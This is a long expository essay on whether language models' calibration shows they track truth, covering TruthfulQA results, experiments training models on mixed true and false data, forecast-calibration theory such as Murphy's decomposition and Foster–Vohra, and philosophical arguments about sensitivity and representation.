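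| Earlier statement | Probability of a careful writer | Probability that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| One true statement | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One false statement | 0.08 | 0.44 |

To make these predictions, a model must have some information about whether the earlier statement was true. Log loss can therefore reward a model for representing truth, but only because this helps it predict text. After an obvious error, the same information leads the model to assign a lower probability to a true continuation.

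### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed TruthfulQA, the best-known test of questions whose common answers in text are false, to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that have a high likelihood under the training distribution. A model that claims cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may have learned the pattern in its training text, whereas one that gets the product of two large numbers wrong has usually failed to learn it.

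TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and superstitions. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and removed those that the largest version of GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world. When asked how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire in real life, GPT-3 recommended inviting the vampire in and staking it. That would be a good continuation of a horror story, but it is false by this standard.

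An answer counts as truthful here if it avoids false statements, so "No comment" is truthful. Human judges separately rated whether each answer was informative. The table gives results for GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. The last column is an average truth score, from 0 to 1, on questions the researchers had not tested on the model beforehand.

| Parameters and prompt | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truth score, untested questions |
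|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, standard | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 0.378 |
| 1.3 billion, standard | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion, standard | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 0.258 |
| 175 billion, standard | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 0.284 |
| 175 billion, "helpful" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 0.595 |
| 175 billion, "harmful" | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 0.157 |

A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both truthful and informative.

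Lin and colleagues found that larger models were less truthful. In one published example, the question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at imitating the training distribution, including its popular errors.

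The table supports a weaker version of that claim. Much of the decline in truthfulness occurred because small models gave uninformative answers more often, and those count as truthful. At every model size, about a fifth of the informative answers were true. Choosing questions that the largest model got wrong also made that model look worse. On the questions not tested beforehand, it scored slightly better than the model with 6.7 billion parameters.

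Two other results support the imitation explanation. Lin and colleagues scored the probability of prepared true and false answers, which removes the effect of vague replies, and larger models still did worse. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. In every model family, larger models answered these changed questions more truthfully, so the form of the questions can't explain the failures.

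The model's truthfulness depended heavily on the prompt. With the same parameters, about 34% of its informative answers were true with the helpful prompt and about 11% with the harmful one. The helpful prompt also made vague answers much more common, which accounts for most of the increase in truthfulness.

The decline with size did not last. A later appendix by Lin and colleagues covers several newer models, including Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model pretrained on data filtered more heavily for quality, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 OpenAI post-trained on human preferences. Both became more truthful with size at the largest scales. So did an Anthropic model after its developers trained it to behave as though a prompt asking for honest answers were always present. Without that training, it showed the old decline. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi,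 Rando and colleagues, 2023) also cites a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues that found a U-shaped trend, with truthfulness first falling and then rising as models grew.

A U-shape is compatible with log loss. Many popular errors have articles that correct them, so a larger model might learn that a question about cracking knuckles or smashing mirrors often comes before a correction. The text that follows such questions would then state the truth more often than the web as a whole does. This explanation is speculative, and models trained after 2021 may also have seen the benchmark and its answers.

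A further problem is that a high score on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a model has overcome popular misconceptions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. False options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was likely to be correct. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version meant to fix this, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*.

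A model that sees all the options could use these clues, which may also help explain why Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA with lettered options, even though Nakkiran and colleagues regard the benchmark as out of distribution. A mixture of misconceptions and scattered errors, as in the example with 100 questions, could also produce a good calibration diagram.

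"Out of distribution" needs care as an explanation. The questions in TruthfulQA are ordinary English sentences that many people ask online, though true answers may rarely follow them. Unless researchers check how text continues after such questions, they could apply the label "out of distribution" to any test on which a model is miscalibrated, which would make the theory hard to refute.

### Training on known mixtures of truth and error

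For most questions, nobody knows what proportion of the answers in web text are true, but researchers can build a small corpus where they know the proportion. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type followed the same false rule.

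Krestnikov listed every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced, then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to all the solutions. A model that matched the text would give it 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When they followed a consistent false rule, the model gave it 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the two solutions had the same length.

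At the lowest possible log loss, the model would match the text's proportions and the share would be 50%. The extra nine points are a modest advantage for the truth that comes from how a real network learns, not from the objective. Smaller models trained on the same corpus had shares below 50%, partly because they gave probability to solutions that never appeared in training.

A more common test makes the advantage look much bigger. It compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, and the model ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4% of pairs. But a model can do well on this test just by matching how often each solution appears in its training text. If half the solutions in the text are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors, such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error only 5%.

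The way errors are split among different wrong answers still matters to someone who wants the most probable answer. When 86-million-parameter models always chose the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. Krestnikov notes that the split could produce this difference without making the correct answer more probable.

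Frequency mattered most for consistent errors. Models ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had less effect. When they made up 80% of the solutions, models still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, more than its 20% share of the corpus.

Another experiment tested whether it matters that a model can predict the errors. The table's measurements come from models with 474 million parameters, on problems that were not in the training data. In the three rows that mention digits, the wrong solution added a number from a list of ten, and digits visible in the problem determined which one.

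| How the corpus chose the wrong solution | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.4% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| No wrong solutions in the corpus | 97.2% |

The correct solution did worst when the error depended on a single digit, the easiest of the digit patterns to learn. Even then, the model gave it almost twice the probability of the wrong solution that the pattern selected. The correct solution's share was low because the model also gave probability to other wrong solutions, so the model may have learned less arithmetic. The difference between random errors and the one-digit pattern persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

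Models can favor the correct solution even when the error is consistent. In a separate corpus, one false rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem, and the correct solution received 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models favor the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe, but Krestnikov withdrew the claim because the effect disappeared once all the possible errors were counted.

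The finding about consistent errors has some support outside mathematics. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs using fixed substitutions, such as changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and trained models on an even mix of true and altered text. When tested on true and altered versions of new paragraphs, the models gave the true version a higher average probability per token in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The models were small and the errors artificial, so these percentages are a poor guide to large models, but they fit the example with 100 questions. The truth remains the most frequent answer when errors are scattered, but it may not when many texts share the same error.

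### Recognizing reliable sources

Krestnikov's mathematics problems did not indicate which kind of solution would follow. Joshi and colleagues instead studied equations that each began with the name of their source. They used an artificial language in which every arithmetic operator had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1.

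Three sources used all four operators in the training data, and four new sources used only the first three. In one corpus, two of the three sources that used all four operators were reliable on every operator and the third on none. In the other corpus, each of these three sources was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap between sources. The researchers then tested how the model completed the new sources' equations with the fourth operator.

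In the corpus where reliability was consistent across operators, the model gave true answers for a new source that had been reliable on the first three. In the other corpus, it gave false answers for that source, because the most similar source in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator. The model had seen true answers for every operator in both corpora, but the second had no pattern connecting reliability on one subject with reliability on another. Joshi and colleagues call such a pattern a truthful persona.

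They also trained simple classifiers to extract answers from the model's internal features just before it answered. In the corpus with consistent sources, the classifiers recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, well above their accuracy for an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both answers, then used the source's name to select one.

In the toy corpus of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), each example makes two statements, which are either both true or both filled in at random. A model can therefore use the first statement to predict whether the second will be true. If 10% of examples are random and there are 100 possible answers, doing this lowers the best possible loss on the second answer from 0.78 to 0.47 nats. Training therefore strongly favors recognizing truth, and the model's internal features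 did come to separate true examples from false ones.

It is less clear whether web text has enough of this structure. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a post-trained model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. According to human judges, its truthfulness on the remaining, unrelated questions rose from 32% to 58%. On misconceptions from another collection, it rose only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Training on false answers instead reduced truthfulness on these misconceptions to 31%. The large gain within TruthfulQA may partly reflect habits that suit the benchmark, such as answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct.

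In ordinary text, true statements usually sound true, so a model could learn to distinguish true from false or what sounds true from what sounds false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) separates these two distinctions by showing a model examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then testing it on popular misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Models switched back and forth between the two distinctions during pretraining and did not steadily improve at recognizing truth. Because the examples shown to the model fit both distinctions equally well, a wrong answer about Mercury doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

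## How a forecaster can be calibrated and know little

Even when the outcomes are undisputed facts, a forecaster can be calibrated and know almost nothing about them. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. It then rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecast is the same under a clear sky as in a thunderstorm, and anyone with a rainfall record could produce it. An event's long-run frequency is its base rate, so we can call this the base-rate forecaster.

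Calibration tests catch bad forecasters. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Pessimists gave their bleak scenarios a probability of 70%, but only 12% came true. It is harder to say what a forecaster has achieved by passing the test.

### Murphy's decomposition

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, into three terms. Group the $N$ occasions by forecast, so that the $n_k$ occasions in group $k$ all have forecast $f_k$. Let $\bar o_k$ be the frequency of the event in that group and $\bar o$ its frequency overall. Then

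$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Within one group, the average squared error is $(f_k-\bar o_k)^2+\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$. Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability, and averaging the second gives uncertainty minus resolution.

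Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events. For the base-rate forecaster, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the whole score is uncertainty, $0.3\times0.7=0.21$.

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two calibrated forecasters in a town where it rains every other day. One always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, and the other correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. The table adds two uncalibrated forecasters.

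| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The forecaster in the third row is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful than the calibrated one in the first. Even the last forecaster has full resolution, because someone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and always be right. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out in a guide to checking forecasts that a statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. For example, changing the number in a constant forecast only gives another constant forecast.

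### Two models on four-option questions

Two models can also be equally calibrated but differ in knowledge on exam questions with four options. Model A gives every option a probability of 25%. Model B gives the correct option 100% on half the questions and gives every option 25% on the rest. Both have zero calibration error, because options given 25% are correct a quarter of the time and options given 100% are always correct.

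| What the score covers | Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | A | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Chosen answer | B | 0 | 0.141 | 0.234 | 0.094 |
| All four options | A | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| All four options | B | 0 | 0.094 | 0.1875 | 0.094 |

Model B's score is half of Model A's by either method. When only the chosen answer is scored, the uncertainty terms differ because the event is "this model's answer is right", and Model A is right 25% of the time while Model B is right 62.5% of the time. Model B has higher uncertainty, but its resolution more than offsets this. When all four options are scored, the events are the same for both models, and the entire difference in score comes from resolution.

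*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every proper score, including log loss, and proves that a better-informed forecaster has better resolution. For log loss, resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome. This is the average amount, in nats, by which the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Model A's log loss on the right option is 1.39 nats per question, and Model B's is 0.69.

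Here, one forecaster is "better informed" than another, roughly, if adding noise to the first's predictions could produce the second's. Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way, and which of them scores better may then depend on the scoring rule. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on half the days and 20% on the others. Another is certain and right on 30% of days and says 50% on the rest. The first has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.175), but the second has the better log loss (0.485 against 0.500). Foster and Hart (2026) give another such reversal between perfectly calibrated forecasters in *Proper Calibeating*. They also prove that calibration depends less on the choice of score, since forecasts whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score also have vanishing calibration error under every bounded proper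 score, a class that excludes log loss.

Calibration also has practical value, which Foster and Hart express in terms of regret. Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 3 units and getting soaked a loss of 10, so carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 30%. If it rains on 40% of the days when the forecast is 20%, people who trust that forecast leave the umbrella at home and lose an average of 4 units on those days, when carrying it would have lost them 3. When forecasts are calibrated, nobody can do better by treating a forecast as a different probability. But in the town where it rains on 30% of days, someone relying on the base-rate forecaster still loses an average of 3 units a day whether or not they carry an umbrella, while someone with a perfect forecaster loses 0.9.

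### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Forecasters who treat probabilities as degrees of belief usually accept a standard called coherence, which requires their probabilities to obey the laws of probability. Otherwise, they would consider some set of bets fair even though it is certain to lose money. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who see each day's outcome before forecasting the next must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

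His theorem covers more than ordinary calibration. It applies to any set of days chosen by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knows the day before, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after rain". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinking to zero.

The proof uses the daily surprise, the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. According to the forecaster's own beliefs, each surprise has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand and a variance of at most 1/4, and surprises on different days are uncorrelated. So over 100 preselected days, the average surprise has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, and this limit shrinks toward zero as the number of days grows.

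All these probabilities are the forecaster's own. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects to be perfectly calibrated, but is unlikely to stay calibrated for long.

Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a median for each day's temperature, and on 80 of 100 days the temperature is higher. The forecaster had given such a result a probability below one in a billion. A sensible person would suspect a systematic fault and adjust the next forecast. But a coherent forecaster's median already takes the past 100 days into account, so any further correction is incoherent. The theorem also requires forecasters to give zero probability to lasting miscalibration, which is common in real people.

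Kadane found the theorem less troubling. He replied that it concerns the infinitely distant future, and that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a belief about a limit. That defense is logically sound, but it means calibration can't be used to check a coherent person's forecasts over any observable period. Dawid had doubted that any coherent system of beliefs could correct itself and stay calibrated whatever happened, but he had not ruled it out. Oakes (1985) proved that no such system exists.

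### Objections to calibration as a standard

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that if every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, then expected long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

He also argued that calibration over a short run rewards forecasters for hiding what they know. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80% today and 20% tomorrow, independently. Honest forecasts put each day in its own group, and the expected squared calibration error is 0.16. If the forecaster says 50% on both days, the days form one group and the expected error falls to 0.08. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, because the Brier score, unlike a calibration score on its own, is a proper score.

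*The calibration question* (1984) argues that a long-run frequency has no bearing on the probability of any particular event. It proposes treating calibration as a property of all of a person's opinions taken together, and proves that every coherent set of opinions is then well calibrated. Calibration in this sense would not distinguish one coherent forecaster from another.

These objections are reasons not to measure judgment by calibration alone, but they are a much weaker defense of poor calibration. People who gave 70% to scenarios that came true 12% of the time were plainly doing something wrong.

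In an example from Dawid's paper, a forecaster is calibrated despite having a wrong theory of the weather. The forecaster assumes that days are independent, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and after $r$ wet days out of $n$ gives the next day a probability of rain of $(r+1)/(n+2)$. If the frequency of rain converges, these forecasts converge to the same value. Suppose that half of all days are wet but that each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. The forecasts approach 50% and are calibrated in the long run, even though the days are not independent. Checking only the days that follow rain exposes the mistake, because 90% of them are wet.

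### How to be calibrated on any sequence

The base-rate forecaster needs a stable frequency of rain. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes their predictions can become calibrated on any sequence of events, even when the frequency keeps changing or an opponent chooses the outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about how the sequence arises.

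A forecaster must randomize to guarantee calibration against any opponent. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an opponent who hears each forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the calibration error is at least that large too. An opponent who knows a forecaster's fixed rule can do the same without hearing the forecasts. If the forecaster chooses each forecast at random, the opponent can know the probability of each choice but not which one the forecaster will make.

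The existence proof in Foster and Vohra's later survey treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomization. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to, say, the nearest 1%. Over a long enough period, the calibration error would be little more than the rounding error. The minimax theorem implies that in a finite game like this, players who can randomize do as well choosing first as second. So the forecaster must have some randomized strategy that achieves the same expected error without knowing Nature's strategy.

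*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an explicit method. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 100% into equal intervals, uses only their midpoints as forecasts, and records how often it has rained after each one.

1. If the frequency for some midpoint lies inside its own interval, use that midpoint. One that has never been used counts as inside.
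2. Otherwise, find two neighboring midpoints where rain has been too frequent for the lower one and too rare for the upper one. Choose between them at random, favoring the one with the smaller error.

A pair like this always exists in the second case. Rain can't be too rare for the lowest interval or too frequent for the highest, so the error must change from too frequent to too rare somewhere between them.

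Suppose the method uses only two forecasts, 25% for the lower half of the range and 75% for the upper half. So far, it has rained on 24 of the 40 days with a forecast of 25%, 4 more than half, and on 24 of the 60 days with a forecast of 75%, 6 fewer than half. The method now chooses 25% with probability $6/(4+6)=0.6$ and 75% with probability 0.4.

| Next day | Errors if the forecast is 25% | Errors if the forecast is 75% | Expected sum of squared errors |
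|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4.5 and 6 | 4 and 5.5 | 52.25 |
| Dry | 3.5 and 6 | 4 and 6.5 | 52.25 |

The sum of squares was $4^2+6^2=52$, and it rises by 0.25 on average whatever the weather. In general, the average rise is at most 1 a day. After $T$ days the errors therefore total on the order of $\sqrt T$ days, and this total divided by $T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows. With many narrow intervals, the forecasts can get as close to calibration as we like, and the random choice affects only the last digit.

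This forecaster uses no meteorology, only a record of its own past forecasts and their outcomes. The method therefore doesn't work for someone who must answer a list of questions without learning any results along the way.

Harder tests of the same kind don't help much. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and very probably pass anyone who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use a randomized method that passes with the same high probability on every sequence. In a version by Vovk, a skeptic bets against the forecasts, and the forecaster can keep the skeptic from becoming infinitely rich.

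These theorems prove that such methods exist, but not that they are practical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. The theorems also don't show that any particular forecaster passed without knowledge. They do show that a good calibration record alone is not enough to infer that a forecaster understands the process. A method of this kind makes past forecasts agree with past outcomes, but it doesn't ensure that the next forecast will be informative.

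### Resolution

The base-rate forecaster has no resolution, and relabeling its forecasts can't create any. No method can guarantee resolution on every sequence, because fair coin tosses can't be predicted. Resolution that persists over many cases therefore shows that the forecasts contain information about the outcomes.

A good Brier score doesn't show where a forecaster's information came from. Foster and Hart's work on "calibeating" gives a method for taking it from another forecaster. Each day, the user looks up the other forecaster's prediction and announces how often it rained on earlier days with the same prediction. In the long run, the user's Brier score is at least as good as the other forecaster's would be after a perfect correction for miscalibration. If the other forecaster always gets wet and dry days the wrong way round, the user soon predicts almost perfectly, having learned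 how to interpret those forecasts but nothing about what causes rain.

Measured resolution can also be misleadingly high when groups are small. If a forecaster announces a different random probability every day, each group contains a single day and has a frequency of either 0 or 1, so resolution looks perfect. Reliability is terrible in the same calculation, so a sound assessment needs both terms and enough cases in every group.

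### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration, which large networks can acquire by minimizing loss under certain assumptions, is a stricter standard than calibration overall. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term in 2018. If $\mathcal C$ is the collection of groups, which may overlap, exact multicalibration means that

$$P(y=1\mid f(x)=v,\;x\in S)=v\quad\text{for every group } S\in\mathcal C \text{ and every forecast } v.$$

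Suppose the town with 30% rain has a wet half-year, when it rains on 50% of days, and a dry half-year, when it rains on 10%. The base-rate forecaster, who always forecasts 30%, is miscalibrated in both seasons. A forecaster who is calibrated within each season must forecast 50% on average in the wet season and 10% in the dry season, which means a resolution of at least 0.04, the variance of the two seasonal rates. This forecaster's Brier score is therefore at most 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the base-rate forecaster. So multicalibration, unlike calibration, requires a forecaster to separate cases whenever the listed groups have different rates.

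Whether a forecast counts as calibrated depends on which groups of days are checked. Foster and Vohra give the example of two dry days followed by two wet ones, repeated forever. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. It fails only if the groups checked include one such as "days after two dry days", which are always wet.

Someone could meet the seasonal standard with a calendar and a rainfall record, which is little more knowledge than the base rate. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, a randomized forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on the days selected by each rule in any countable list, even a list of every rule that a computer program could apply. Only calibration on every possible group of days would force the forecasts to equal the true probabilities,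 and no finite set of data could check that.

### Low total loss

When events are hard to predict from their frequency alone, a forecaster needs both calibration and resolution to get a low Brier score or log loss, so neither the base-rate forecaster nor a well-calibrated guesser can do it. A forecaster who discards information to lower the calibration error raises the expected loss, as in the two-day example.

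A Brier score means little without a comparison. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, always saying 2% gives a score of about 0.02. In the town where half the days are wet, the forecaster who says 80% or 20% gets a worse score, 0.16, but knows far more about the weather. The difference shows when each is compared with a forecaster who always gives the local base rate. The desert forecaster shows no improvement, while the town forecaster improves on the base-rate score of 0.25 by 0.09.

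Even a large improvement doesn't show how much the forecaster had left to learn, because the tester usually doesn't know the entropy of the process, which sets the minimum log loss. Foster and Vohra therefore regard proper scores as good for comparing two forecasters but not for establishing that either has the true probabilities. A low loss also doesn't show where the forecasts came from. Someone who copies an expert's forecasts word for word gets the same score as the expert, until the expert stops publishing or starts making mistakes.

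## Whether calibration is evidence of truth-tracking

Someone who copies an expert's forecasts gets the same score as the expert. Similarly, a language model's probabilities could be right only because the people who wrote its training text knew the facts. Whether that counts as tracking the truth depends on what tracking requires.

### Information, sensitivity and representation

The weakest claim is that a model's outputs carry information about the truth, as an encyclopedia does, so that someone who sees them can better predict which statements are true. A reliability diagram can show this if the model has resolution as well as calibration.

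Sensitivity is a stricter condition. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Likewise, a sensitive model would not name Canberra as Australia's capital if Canberra were not the capital. Whether a model meets this condition depends on whether the facts change before or after it is trained. If Australia had kept its seat of government in Melbourne, where it was until 1927, people would have written that Melbourne was the capital, and a model trained on their writing would name Melbourne. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model that had already been trained would still name Canberra.

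A model that learns from text is sensitive to a fact only as far as the writers were. Suppose most websites attribute a saying to the wrong author. The text of those websites could be the same even if the true author were someone else, so the model's answer doesn't depend on who the author was, even if the model is as confident in it as it is that Canberra is Australia's capital. Learning from text doesn't in itself rule out truth-tracking, since people learn most facts that way too. The harder test is whether a model's answers follow the facts when most writing gets them wrong.

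The strongest claim is that the model represents truth itself, meaning that some internal state stands for whether a statement is true and the model uses that state to produce its output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) takes three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use the state for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

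They illustrate the condition about use with a person who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. Researchers who extract accurate probabilities from a model's internal features may likewise have found information that the model doesn't use.

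### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept all the measurements of calibration and still deny that they support sensitivity or representation:

1. Training with log loss produces calibration on ordinary questions whether or not the model tracks the truth beyond what people commonly write.
2. An observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses favors neither.
3. So calibration on ordinary questions does not favor the hypothesis that the model tracks the truth.

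The second premise follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $T$ be the hypothesis that the model's answers follow the truth even where common text departs from it, let $C$ be the hypothesis that they follow common text, and let $E$ be a test result. Then

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid C)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the ratio affects the beliefs of someone who starts out undecided between the two hypotheses.

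| Result | Probability if the model tracks truth | Probability if it follows common text | Likelihood ratio | Belief in tracking, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on ordinary questions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Miscalibrated on ordinary questions | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Mostly right, and calibrated, where common text is wrong | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 89% |
| Any other result where common text is wrong | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

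With these numbers, good calibration on trivia barely raises the odds, while poor calibration would have halved them. Twenty good results would together multiply the odds by about 3 if they were independent. The actual increase would be smaller, because whatever made the model calibrated on one quiz probably makes it calibrated on the next.

The eightfold change depends on the 0.10, which assumes that a model following common text would rarely get such questions right. But such a model might have learned to expect corrections after questions about popular errors. If that raised the 0.10 to 0.40, the ratio would fall to 2 and belief would reach only 67%.

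The argument's first premise is its weak point, because nobody has proved that log loss always produces calibration, or that it does so equally often under both hypotheses. The premise also doesn't affect whether a model's outputs carry information. Outputs that have both calibration and resolution, measured against true answers, already carry information about the truth.

### Whether predicting text requires truth

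One reply is that a model can't predict truthful text well without information about what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann develop this reply against Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan, who had argued that a system built to predict words has no use for truth. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, being able to tell true from false might help a model predict the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument from next-word training, along with the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do.

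The reply is most convincing for text that depends on the facts in too many ways for a model to memorize. For example, a programming manual may show a short program followed by its output. To predict the output of a new program, a model has to do something close to running it.

However, this shows only that tracking the truth could be useful for prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves point to models from evolutionary theory in which agents gain nothing from accurate beliefs, or do better without beliefs, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. Calibration also has no special role in the reply, because a model that has learned only how often programs print each kind of output could be calibrated about the next output too. Low loss on this kind of text is better support for the reply, because achieving it requires resolution.

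### Resolution on questions the model has not seen

A better reply therefore relies on resolution as well as calibration. There are about eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so no training set can contain most of their products. Suppose a model is highly confident about the products it gets right and doubtful about the ones it gets wrong. Neither a base rate nor a memorized list could explain this, so the model must have learned something general about multiplication.

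A sceptic who thinks that models only repeat phrases cannot explain such a result. A more careful sceptic can accept it. Written arithmetic is nearly always correct, so a model that has learned the rule people follow when they write products gives the same answers as one that tracks arithmetic truth. Distinguishing the two requires training text that contains errors. When all the errors in the text followed one false rule, Krestnikov's small models learned that rule about as readily as the true one.

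On trivia the reply is weaker still, because a question can be new even when the fact that answers it appears in thousands of training documents. Resolution then shows how much of the text the model absorbed. The model does have information about the world, but it got that information from writers and will repeat their mistakes.

### Calibration about the model's own knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model "must know something about what it knows" if it gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" This calibration is harder to explain as repetition of what people usually write, because no website records whether a particular model will get a particular trivia question right.

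*Looking Inward* (2024) gives a cleaner example of this kind of self-knowledge. Researchers trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character of the next word in a list of animals. On this task, the training reduced the average calibration error of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 23.0 to 8.7. When a model trained on another model's behavior instead, the error fell only to 21.3. The training data contained only the most likely response to each prompt, yet the models also became calibrated about their second and third most likely responses. For the Llama model, the gains on other properties were smaller.

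The sceptic answers that knowing what one will say is different from knowing whether it is true. A model that confidently repeats a misconception may predict its own answer perfectly. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, semantic calibration can arise only if the model can predict its own answers, whether they are true or false. Self-knowledge therefore helps explain calibration, but it doesn't have to come from tracking the world.

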